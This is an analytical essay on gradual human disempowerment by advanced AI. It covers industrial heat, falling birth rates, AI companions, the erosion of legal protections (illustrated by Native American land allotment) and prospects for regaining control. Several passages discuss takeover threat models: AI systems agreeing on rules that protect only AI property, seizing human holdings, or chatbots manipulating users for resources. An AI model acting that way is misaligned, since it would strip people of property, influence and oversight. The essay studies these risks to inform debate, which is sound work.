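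Cooling is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Zhu and Zhu explain that equipment in orbit can cool itself only by radiating heat, and that gigawatts of computing would need radiators covering several square kilometres. Radiators of that size seem manageable for an economy that could cover a continent with solar panels. Zhu and Zhu also point out that rocket launches release heat on Earth, so an orbital data centre has to run long enough to offset the heat from its own launch.

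It is harder to predict when industry would move off Earth. Mines, factories and power lines are already here, and companies will keep building here for as long as it is cheaper. Forethought expects growth to slow near Earth's limits until industry can expand beyond the planet, which suggests that industry could fill the planet first. A tax on waste heat and land use would make companies move sooner. Without one, they might move only after people had lost a tolerable climate and much of their farmland.

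### Whether regulation would hold

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not to stop it. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them too, China could build a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from using the robots, and any country that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years.

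Suppose ten blocs each use a tenth of the world's energy, and nine hold their use constant while the tenth increases its use by 30% a year. World energy use still reaches 60 times its present level in about 24 years, compared with 16 if all ten grew at that rate. If the tenth bloc instead doubled its industry every year, its industry would exceed that of the other nine combined in a little over three years, and they might then be unable to force it to stop.

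Binder's argument is about stopping growth, however, and people could survive a great deal of growth if states limited where industry was built and how much heat and pollution it released. Such limits would cost much less than a ban and would be easier to check, because nobody could hide enough industry to heat the planet. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nearly all of those chemicals are now out of production. Substitutes for them were affordable. Alternatives to fossil fuels were more expensive for a long time, and decades of negotiations over carbon dioxide have not yet stopped the warming. A heat limit might go more like the ozone agreement if industry could be moved into space cheaply, and otherwise more like the carbon negotiations. Like taxes on capital, though, it would help only while governments were still accountable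 to people.

### Whether selfish owners would protect the planet

Even owners of industry who cared about nobody else would need air, water and a bearable temperature. This would give them a powerful reason to keep the planet habitable if only a few people controlled all industry, but a weaker one if ownership were divided among many. One of a thousand equal owners gets all the profit from building another power station but suffers only a small part of the harm from the warming it causes, so each may keep building even though all of them would prefer a limit. They could agree to a limit, but some owners might refuse to join, as can happen with agreements between governments.

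AI systems that owned or ran companies for their own purposes would have less reason than humans to limit global warming. A hotter planet would make their computers harder to cool, but machines can work in heat that kills people, so these systems would start protecting the climate later than humans would.

Rich people could also protect themselves without protecting the planet. If keeping people in cooled buildings took one kilowatt per person, doing so for all of today's roughly eight billion people would use less than 1% of the energy in an economy 60 times the size of today's. Growing all their food under lamps might take ten times as much. For a million owners and their families, cooling and food together would take less than 0.01% of that economy's energy. Self-interest would lead the owners to pay for their own shelters, but not for anyone else's.

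## How the human population could dwindle without force

Humanity could die out over many generations if people had too few children, even if they kept a habitable planet, enough food and their own land. They might prefer other ways of living to raising a family, or come to believe that machines should inherit the Earth.

### Ideas that no longer need living believers

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. Disease was already spreading through the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa slaughtered about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit argues that nobody holds this belief today because ideas used to need living people to remember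 and repeat them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them.

Kulveit compares ideas to germs. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, which limits how deadly it can become. But a germ that lives mainly in another species and only occasionally infects humans can keep spreading however many humans it kills. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could be that other species for ideas, which would remove the limit on how harmful culture can become to humans.

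Davidson rejects much of their paper but accepts this point. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he writes that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint will end when nobody needs human work.

Losing the limit would let harmful ideas last without itself making ideas harmful. One commenter on Kulveit's post asks why ideas that spread among AI systems would be bad for people rather than neutral. Another points out that the Xhosa survived and now number more than nine million. People can also see when a belief is ruining their neighbours, although this check works badly if the belief does no immediate damage. For example, someone who decides not to have children may be richer and better rested, and the harm appears only in the size of later generations.

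Human movements that promote childlessness have tended to fade, though slowly, because their members leave no children to carry them on. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, but they depended on converts and have almost died out. AI systems, however, could keep recommending a childless life long after its human advocates were gone.

### How far birth rates have fallen

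The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the global birth rate at 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In a newer paper, which Aris (2026) describes in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that in 2026 the rate probably fell below replacement, the level at which each generation is as large as the last. That level is about 2.1 in rich countries, but they put it nearer 2.20 worldwide because more people die young in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

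Fertility in some places is already far below replacement. The European Union's rate was 1.34 births per woman in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026), and South Korea's is about 0.8. Singapore's fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, and its government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026.

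Such incentives may not achieve much. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) conclude that incentives can change annual fertility rates a lot but have little effect on how many children women have over their lives. Where lifetime fertility has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) projects that all 44 populations with fertility rates below 1.5 in 2023 will still be below that level in 2038, whereas the UN projects that only 35 will.

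AI did not start the decline in fertility. The global rate was about 5 children per woman in 1950 and had fallen by more than half by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

### What a low birth rate does over ten generations

Suppose women have 1.4 children on average and the replacement rate is 2.1. Each generation is then 1.4/2.1, or about two thirds, the size of the last. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the population is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.7%, of its original size. A population of 8 billion would fall to about 140 million, roughly the population of Russia today.

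| Children per woman | Share left after ten generations | People left, from 8 billion | Years until fewer than 10,000 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 21% | 1.7 billion | 2,600 |
| 1.4 | 1.7% | 140 million | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.06% | 5 million | 550 |
| 0.8 | 0.006% | 500,000 | 420 |

The real decline would start later, because birth rates are still high in some countries and the world has many young people who have yet to have children. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) tracks births and deaths by age in every country. It projects that the population would fall to 1 billion in 2370 if the global birth rate settled at 1.4 children per woman after 2100.

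Longer lives would not change these results much. Spears and colleagues already assume that life expectancy rises to 100, and they get very similar results with 120. When people live longer, more generations are alive at once, but at 1.4 children per woman, each is still a third smaller than the one before. Doubling the human lifespan would roughly double the population at any later date, which would offset only about 50 years of decline.

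Ending ageing would make a much bigger difference. If everyone's risk of death stayed at 1 in 1,000 per year, the population would take almost 700 years to halve, even if nobody had another child.

A population of 140 million is far from extinction, but Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, worry that a disaster could wipe out a small population when a larger one would survive. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, projects that a constant fertility rate of about 1.35 would leave fewer than 10,000 people soon after the year 3000. This projection deserves little trust because it assumes that human behaviour won't change for a thousand years.

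### What AI companions could add

Kulveit and colleagues observe that few people can get limitless affection, patience and understanding from other humans, and that AI systems can easily provide them. Some people already have AI romantic partners. Spears and colleagues attribute part of the fall in birth rates to better alternatives to having a child, such as education and paid work. An AI companion that never tires or leaves could become another alternative, first to a partner and perhaps later to a child.

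Even a small effect would compound. If companions led one in five would-be mothers to have no children, a birth rate of 1.4 children per woman would drop to 1.12. After ten generations, the population would be about a ninth as large as it would have been without the companions.

Nobody can yet measure how AI companions affect lifetime births, because a woman who started using one at 20 in 2023 is only 23 now. Researchers will also have to work out whether companions keep people single or whether single people are more likely to want them. The blog post *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (2026) mentions a paper arguing that smartphones helped to lower births, presumably because some people became content to be alone. But the decline in births is still poorly understood. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered income, housing costs, childcare, women's education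 and urbanisation, and found that none of them explains the pattern.

AI could also make it easier to have children. NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) quotes Sarah Harris, a mother in Vermont who had a daughter at 37 and decided that one child was enough, partly because of the cost. Robots that cleaned, cooked and helped with a baby at night might change such decisions. Singapore's experience suggests that money alone does not change them, but robots would also save parents time and sleep.

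### Why people might favour their own replacement

Successionism, the acceptance of AI as humanity's replacement, could weaken people's wish to have descendants. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit asks why the view might spread, whether or not it is true. Many AI developers know the arguments that their work could end in disaster, but they want to think of themselves as good people. Other people find it sad that machines may surpass them at everything they take pride in. Both groups would feel better if they saw AI systems as humanity's children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children", and the machine learning pioneer Richard Sutton has compared AI systems to children who grow up and become independent.

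AI systems can also spread the view. Kulveit argues that chatbot characters that claim to be conscious and form emotional bonds with users are better at getting people to give them resources. But developers train their products to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious. Kulveit doesn't know what the overall effect will be.

In the discussion of his Xhosa post, Kulveit lists ways things could go wrong for humanity without a coup or a war. People might hand their resources to AI successors, retreat into machines that give them constant pleasure, or "merge" with AI until they are little more than its puppets. Another participant imagines everyone being persuaded to upload their minds to computers, which would leave no biological humans.

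Kulveit's account explains why successionism appeals to AI developers better than why everyone else would accept it. He quotes prominent supporters but doesn't estimate how many people agree with them, and he notes that most people want their children to inherit the future. Warning the world about AI can also make someone feel heroic, so his method could be used against beliefs he shares.

### Whether wealthy people would keep culture safe

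Davidson expects human wealth to limit harmful culture. AI systems may produce most of what people watch and read, but humans will decide what sells if they still have most of the money. People have strong instincts against dying, and they would see that those who fell for manipulative products were doing badly and would copy those who were flourishing.

A commenter on the Xhosa post objects that money doesn't protect people from ideas, because culture helps determine what rich people want. The commenter's example is the philosopher William MacAskill, who has no superhuman powers of persuasion but helped develop ideas that led many people to give away money or change careers. The commenter expects advanced AI to be at least as good at this.

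Davidson's objection works well against ideas that quickly kill or impoverish their believers, but less well against childlessness, because a couple without children may look more successful than their neighbours with three. Davidson also grants that very anti-human cultures could evolve if people had already lost their wealth and legal protections.

Honest advice could also help. One commenter guesses that even if people had AI advisers that tried to do what their users wanted, harmful ideas would have about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The commenter thinks things would probably go wrong without such advisers, whether or not harmful ideas were a real threat.

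### Whether high-fertility groups would reverse the decline

The ten-generation calculation treats humanity as one group, but some communities have far more children than others. Suppose 1% of people belong to a community that averages three children per woman, all of whom stay in it, while everyone else averages 1.4. After ten generations, the world's population is 37% of its original size instead of 1.7%. By then, about 95% of people belong to the community, and the world's population is growing by about 40% a generation.

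Galiani and Sosa (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Composition Beats Collapse*. In their model, fitted to American and global data, parents choose how many children to have and try to pass on their traditions. Communities that have many children and keep them as members make up a growing share of the population, until the population as a whole grows. Galiani and Sosa consider extinction unlikely even if every country stays below replacement fertility.

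In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) reply that children often don't live as their parents did. Without converts, a community grows only if the number of children per woman who keep its habits is above the replacement rate of 2.1. A community with three children per woman therefore has to keep more than 70% of them to grow (3 × 0.7 = 2.1).

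Birth rates are also falling inside high-fertility groups. Arenberg and colleagues examined 48 mostly developing countries with about 60% of the world's births, and found declines in all but two. In the United States, religious women still have more children than non-religious women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

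In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson finds it suspicious that high-fertility groups did not rescue the ancient Greek and Roman empires during their centuries of decline.

AI could make it harder for communities with high birth rates to keep their children as members, because a child with an AI tutor or companion would encounter outside ideas every day. Parents could respond by banning these tools, much as the Amish restrict technology, or by using AI that teaches their own traditions. Low birth rates alone would cause extinction only if every such community failed, including any that formed later. That seems unlikely, although the population could still become very small before one of them grew large enough to reverse the decline.

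### Whether a freely chosen decline is a catastrophe

A smaller population isn't necessarily worse off. Demographers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis argue that lasting low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The most developed countries have declining birth rates, endangering their economies* (2026). Weil (2024) also argues, in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, that replacement fertility is not the best rate to aim for. Spears and colleagues calculate that if fertility started returning to replacement in 2175, the population would settle between 2 and 4 billion, which few people would call a catastrophe.

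But if the decline never stopped, only about 26 billion more people might ever be born, according to some projections by Spears and colleagues. That is roughly three millionths of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives that Bostrom thinks possible on Earth alone. By his definition, this would be an existential catastrophe even if every couple had chosen freely, unless AI successors counted as worthy heirs. People who think that nobody is harmed by never being born may disagree.

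It is also unclear how free the choice would be. Couples decide how many children to have, but none of them chooses extinction. Dougan compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which individually reasonable choices add up to a result nobody wanted. If a company had trained an AI companion to hold its users' attention, the company might have partly caused their wish to stay single.

People could later choose to have more children. If the last 140 million people started having three children per woman, the population would return to 8 billion in about 11 generations, or 340 years. But they would need land and homes for those children. If the owners of machines had bought up the empty land during the decline, a decline that began as a free choice could become permanent.

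## How legal protections for powerless people erode over time

Many proposals for keeping people alive in an automated economy are laws. A basic income, a ban on selling farmland or a limit on industrial heat would have to stay in force for as long as people needed it, possibly forever. Every recession, war and change of government would give somebody a new chance to weaken these protections. Opponents could try again the year after a failed attempt, but once they succeeded, the people who had lost a protection would have no leverage from strikes, taxes or soldiers to win it back.

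### How a small yearly risk adds up

The hazard rate of a protection is the chance that it will end in a given year, if it is still in force when the year begins. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance that it lasts *t* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. At 1% a year, a protection has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.7% chance of lasting five centuries, even though the people living under it would probably think it safe and would almost certainly be right in any one year. Small yearly cuts to a payment would compound in the same way.

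A legal protection can last for ever only if its yearly risk of ending falls towards zero fast enough that the risks for all future years add up to a finite number. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and falls by a fiftieth each year, to 0.98% in the second year and about 0.13% after a century. The yearly risks then add up to 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, and the chance of lasting for ever is about *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%.

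| Hazard rate | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 1% of itself a year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 2% of itself a year | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 2% of itself a year, but never below 0.1% | 65% | 43% | 0% |

Nobody knows the real hazard rates, and a long period of safety would not reveal them. A protection whose hazard rate levels off at 0.1% is exactly as likely to survive its first century as one whose rate keeps shrinking. The disagreement about whether powerless humans could rely on the law is therefore mostly about whether the hazard rate would fall towards zero.

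An economy run at machine speed might also fit more decisions into each year. Suppose AI systems reviewed every budget ten times a year, and each review was as risky as a whole year of politics is now. A protection with a constant 1% risk of being removed at each review would have about a 0.004% chance of lasting a century. If each review it survived made the next one 2% less risky, it would have a 61% chance of lasting forever, because more frequent reviews would also make the risk fall sooner. The danger would be greatest if decisions sped up but trust in the protection still grew slowly. If the risk per review fell by only 2% per calendar year, the chance of lasting forever would be under 1%.

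### Why competitors might cut protections

David Duvenaud gives the main reason to expect the hazard to stay high. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that the fastest-growing companies and governments would have an interest in marginalising people, who would look to them like "meddlesome parasites". People would ask for a large share of the economy's output, or at least expensive protection, while contributing nothing in return. Supporters of growth could call these demands speciesist (unfairly biased towards one species), and arguing for them might become illegal in practice. Duvenaud also expects states that let people participate meaningfully in government to be at a disadvantage against states that don't.

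Part of the disadvantage would come from politics rather than spending. If people lived on a basic income and couldn't earn anything more, the main way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their own group more, so many would become full-time activists. In the highlights Wiblin published from their interview, Duvenaud compares them to baby birds cheeping for food, where any food one gets is food another doesn't. A government that wanted steady policies would then have a reason to reduce everyone's political influence.

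The pressure to weaken a protection would depend on what it takes away from everyone else. If payments to support people start at 1% of output and stay the same size while the economy doubles every decade, they would cost about 0.001% of output after a century, which hardly seems worth a political fight. Land set aside for people, however, would cost more and more as rents rose.

Duvenaud's prediction that supporting people would come to look irresponsible therefore applies even to a family living contentedly on one acre. He considers the idea familiar, since people already argue for property taxes on the grounds that they push older residents out of houses larger than they need and make room for families.

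Rob Wiblin objected that people would surely have secured some part of the Earth by then, and that machines could find far more room in space. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so leaving people even half the planet would give up a tiny share of the available energy. Duvenaud answered with the analogy of a monkey in a forest beside a growing city. A single government that liked monkeys could protect the forest. Without one, the city grows piece by piece, because whoever lives at the forest's edge has a lot to gain from clearing the next few trees, and the forest could disappear even if it were a negligible share of the world's land.

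Extending a legal protection to more people could also weaken it. A basic income needs a rule about who qualifies, and Wiblin raises the possibility of people uploading their minds to computers and copying themselves. If a fixed fund paid an equal share to every person, and a court decided that eight trillion copies were persons, each of today's eight billion people would receive about a thousandth as much as before. This could happen without any law being repealed, and many people would consider the ruling a moral advance.

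Duvenaud thinks there is a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100, although this figure also covers sudden AI takeovers. But he admits that he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small income forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. He shows that somebody would usually have a motive to cut that income, but tells us less about how often they would succeed. The best evidence on that is what has happened to people whose property depended on the goodwill of a stronger society.

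### Native American land after 1887

In the nineteenth century the United States signed treaties that reserved land for Native American tribes. Congress then passed the General Allotment Act of 1887, which divided tribal land into plots for individual members. The government treated the remaining land as "surplus" and opened it to settlers. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *History of Indian Land Consolidation*, the act did not require the consent of the tribes or their members, and more than 90 million acres passed out of Native ownership before Congress ended the policy in 1934. The National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* puts the loss at more than 86 million acres.

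*Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a FEMA training page, gives tribal land totals of 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. Tribes lost about 65% of their land in those 47 years, equivalent to losing about 2.2% of the remaining land each year. Most of the lost land was classed as surplus, though swindlers also took plots from individual owners.

The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 gave the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribes unusually strong protection by requiring at least three quarters of their adult men to sign before the tribes could give up any shared land. In 1892 government commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to surrender about 2.15 million acres for $2 million. The government's local agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, which made 456 enough. The Interior Department later found that they had at least 639, which left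 the agreement 23 signatures short. The tribes also said that interpreters had lied to them about the terms, including the price per acre.

The agreement still needed an act of Congress, and the tribes fought it there for years. A bill passed the House of Representatives in 1898 but failed in the Senate. Members introduced new bills in the next Congress, and the tribes held a council and sent a protest. In 1900 a House committee added the agreement to a bill about a reservation in Idaho, without changing that bill's title, and the bill became law. The tribes' opponents needed to succeed only once, so repeated attempts favored them. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 76%.

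Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued after Congress took tribal land that a treaty had protected. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty. The judges reasoned that Congress would otherwise be unable to act "in a possible emergency" if the tribes withheld their consent, but they did not point to any actual emergency. They declined to examine the claims of fraud, presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, and told the tribes to seek any relief from Congress.

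The ruling also relied on the tribes' dependence. It quoted an earlier judgment that called them "wards of the nation" and held that their weakness gave the government a duty to protect them, and therefore the power to do so. A government could apply the same reasoning to people who lived entirely on public support, because if it fed them, it could claim to be the best judge of what to do with their property.

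Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90% between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025). By 1955, when a federal commission awarded the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribes $2 million for land taken illegally, most of the original owners were dead.

This history supports the claim that even a written, specific, decades-old protection can fail when the people it covers have no power to defend it. But one notorious case can't establish a general hazard rate, and the rate in this case changed over time. Congress ended allotment in 1934. In 1987 the Supreme Court struck down a law that transferred tiny inherited shares of land to tribes without paying the heirs, defending property much more firmly than it had for Lone Wolf. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Announces Steps Underway for Implementation of $1.9 Billion Land Buy-Back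 Program* reports that the department holds nearly 46 million acres for tribes and more than 10 million for individuals.

Undoing the damage has been slow. Allotted plots have passed to more heirs with each generation, and one in South Dakota now has nearly 1,150 owners. According to the Department of the Interior's *Ten Years of Restoring Land and Building Trust* (2023), the government paid $1.69 billion for shares in such plots between 2012 and 2022 and returned the equivalent of about 3 million acres to tribal ownership. These purchases consolidated shares in land that had stayed in trust, but did not recover the 90 million acres that had been lost. The department predicts that without further purchases, ownership will be more divided within 15 years than it was before the buying began.

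### A treaty right that grew stronger

In Washington State, a neglected legal protection was revived. Tribes there had signed treaties in the 1850s that confined them to reservations but secured their right to fish at their usual places "in common with all citizens of the territory". State regulations often kept them from those places, and commercial boats caught the salmon before the fish got there. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, reports that by the early 1970s fishermen from the treaty tribes were taking only about 5% of the catch.

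In 1970 the federal government sued Washington State on the tribes' behalf. According to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound, opponents argued that "in common with" gave tribal members only the same chance to fish as everyone else. Judge George Boldt disagreed, and in February 1974 he ruled that the tribes were entitled to up to half of the harvestable fish. Their members made up less than 1% of the state's population, according to Washington Courts. Angry fishermen burned Boldt in effigy, and in 1979 he said they still did, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Remembering Boldt Decision 40 years later*. But the ruling held, and fifty years later The Seattle Times described the tribes as managing the fishery jointly with the state.

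So a small group with little power can regain a right more than a century after signing an agreement for it, even when a much larger group of voters directly loses by it. The hazard-rate model leaves out such recoveries because it treats every loss as final. Suppose instead that a protection has a 1% chance of ending each year and, once it has ended, a 2% chance of returning each year. Over the long run, it would be in force about two thirds of the time.

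If a lapsed protection has a 2% chance of returning each year, the average gap lasts 50 years. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the protection covers. Tribes could survive that long with few salmon, though with great hardship, but nobody can live that long without food. The Washington tribes also had help that people in a fully automated society might lack. They could take their case to newspapers and courts run by other humans, and a national government more powerful than the state took their side. In an automated society, people whose protections had lapsed would need a similar ally among the AI systems or their owners.

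### Whether AI systems would uphold human property

Such an ally might act out of self-interest. Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values* on Overcoming Bias. He compared living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad, where a retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs neighbours who respect property. Hanson thought people could live for a long time on their "retirement income" if the robots dealt with them under the same law that kept the peace among robots. Abolishing that income would then mean weakening a law the robots needed too.

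In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), Guive Assadi argues that AI systems should have the right to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose from a revolution. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he accepts a scenario in which AI systems do nearly all the work and people live on the proceeds of the land and companies they own.

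Assadi's example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and people would stop building things they feared losing. AI systems considering robbing humans would likewise have to wonder who would be next. This deterrent could work even if they didn't care about people or need anything from them. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, instead relies on continuing trade between humans and AI systems to keep the peace, which would be a weaker safeguard once people had little to sell.

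Assadi names three situations in which his argument would fail. A single dominant AI would have nobody else to frighten. AI systems that could coordinate perfectly would not need property law to settle their disputes. And AI systems might agree on a rule that protected only AI property. He thinks all three are less likely if AI systems enter the economy gradually and work for years in organisations that include people. His argument is therefore close to its strongest when disempowerment is gradual.

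Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs could easily settle on a rule that protects only AI property. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs concludes that the farmer is a thief. AIs might also be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting one another's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge it by how they treated humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They can't say how the arrangement would end, but they are confident that the human residents would soon be in charge.

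The hen comparison is a little too easy, because hens have never held title deeds, signed contracts or owned shares in the farm. Allotment is a harder test for Assadi's argument, since the tribes had written agreements with the government that took their land. For 47 years, the government broke up tribal holdings while settlers continued to buy, mortgage and inherit land, including some taken from the tribes. The settlers had little reason to fear being next because everybody knew which group the policy applied to, and the line between humans and machines would be at least as clear.

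Assadi argues that the earlier expulsion of the Cherokees and other tribes in the 1830s harmed the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers and the wars against them became more expensive. Breaking promises did have consequences, but they came from groups that could still fight. He contrasts the expulsions with Thomas Jefferson's previous policy of encouraging tribes to take up modern farming, after which they would need far less land and the government could take most of the rest without harming them. Even this gentler policy might not reassure people who hope to live off their property under AI systems.

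Assadi's best answer is that shared institutions would make human property hard to separate from AI property. If the same courts enforced leases for humans and AI systems, and many companies had both human and AI owners, a rule against human property would also disrupt a great deal of AI property. The Kiowa had no such ties to the settlers' economy. The protection from shared institutions would weaken as humans' holdings shrank.

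Beren argues in a November 2025 essay that people would become safer as their share of a growing economy shrank, because AI systems would gain almost nothing by organising to seize it. Respect for existing property is also an obvious rule for AI systems to settle on when they first join the human economy. They might even support people to show one another that they could be trusted, since this would take few of their resources. Rich countries today spend roughly 30% of their output on welfare and 0.1% on foreign aid, and Beren thinks a billionth of the universe's resources could support trillions of humans.

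The Kiowa case counts against part of this. The 1892 agreement covered 2.15 million acres, only about a thousandth of the land in the contiguous United States. The country as a whole hardly needed that land, but the settlers who wanted farms there did, so they had a reason to keep pressing Congress. A small share is safe from seizure only if it is small to whoever decides whether to take it. Duvenaud's monkey example illustrates the same point.

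Beren accepts that intense competition among AI systems would gradually take away whatever people had, and that a single dominant AI would have no reason to leave them anything unless it was aligned. He doubts that competition would be that intense, partly because AI systems can copy themselves with almost no errors. Mutations cause animal populations to evolve towards whatever traits spread fastest, but an AI system with the goal of preserving humans could make exact copies that still had that goal a million years later. This would be a reason for the risk of people losing their protections to fall towards zero over time, although exact copying would preserve indifference to humans just as well.

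*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes the law's protection as depending on a majority, weighted by power, remaining committed to enforcing it. Majorities today could take small groups' property but mostly don't. The reasons for this restraint should carry over to AI systems if they apply to any agents who live under a common law, but may not if they come from human empathy or conformity.

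Beren and Duvenaud also disagree about when the danger would come. In Beren's account, people would become safer with time. Duvenaud expects people to live well at first, perhaps for a long time, and expects the frightening period to come later, once land or energy runs short. In that case, the risk could stay very low for generations before rising sharply. Who is right may depend on whether industry expands into space before it runs short of room on Earth.

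## Why lost influence might never be regained

Influence can be lost for a very long time without being lost for good. The Washington tribes got their fishing rights back more than a century after signing the treaties. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a failure to recover by a certain date nor a low estimate of the chances proves that recovery is impossible. To show that people could never regain their influence, someone would have to explain why every way of regaining it would remain unavailable, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

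*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. To regain that capacity, people would need to be able to change what the machines were working towards, and to change it again if the first attempt went badly. They would not need to take over the machines' jobs or understand every part of the economy.

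### Leverage and lost skills

Strikes and tax boycotts would lose their force once nobody needed people's work or money, but that loss would be permanent only if machines could also maintain and repair themselves. Until then, the few people whose work was still essential would have a lot of power. In September 2000, a few thousand British farmers and lorry drivers blockaded refineries and fuel depots in protest at fuel taxes, and most of the country's petrol stations ran out of fuel within about a week. People would also regain influence if the automated economy broke down and they could still do its work.

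People who hand work over to AI might lose the skills they need to take it back. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are poorly prepared when they need to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this is starting to happen with AI agents.

The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. Older and stronger evidence from aviation shows that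 pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skill but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites several studies in which people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, or did worse, once they lost access to it. This suggests they had learned little, which is different from losing a skill they already had. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), no study as of March 2026 had followed the same people's attention or writing ability through several years of AI use.

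People can relearn a skill even after everyone has lost it. In the 2000s the United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had retired or left. This took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, but it worked. Relearning how to run a whole economy would take far longer. Lost skills would probably delay a recovery by decades rather than prevent it, so they matter most if something else makes recovery impossible in the meantime.

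### Understanding and coordination

Relearning old jobs would not help much if the economy had become too complex for any person to understand. People could still redirect it, but they would need AI systems that could predict the effects of a change and carry it out faithfully. One honest, capable system might be enough. The loss of understanding would be permanent only if no such system existed, or if people could never tell it apart from dishonest ones.

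To regain influence, people would also have to act together, and they might learn about one another's intentions largely through AI systems. Suppose a million people would each vote for a new party, but only if they expected at least 100,000 others to do the same. If everyone's AI assistant reports that the party has no support, nobody votes for it, which makes the reports accurate. The party would fail even though no assistant lied and nobody banned it.

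*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario, set around 2049, in which governments fall into a similar trap. Their institutions focus on whatever provokes outrage, lose the capacity to deliberate about other problems, and hand more decisions to AI, which weakens them further.

Either trap would last only if people had no other way to find out what their neighbours thought. In 1989 the East German government controlled newspapers and broadcasters, yet the crowds that gathered after prayers in Leipzig's churches grew to about 70,000 by 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. People could still meet in person after AI took over the media, though this would help less if they had come to trust their AI assistants more than their neighbours.

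### An economy too large to catch

People who understood the problem and agreed on a solution might still lack the resources to carry it out. Suppose their resources grow by 3% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 30%. Relative to the rest of the economy, their resources shrink by about 90% every decade. A plan to buy back the most important companies, or to build rivals to them, would be ten times as hard after ten years and about a hundred times as hard after twenty.

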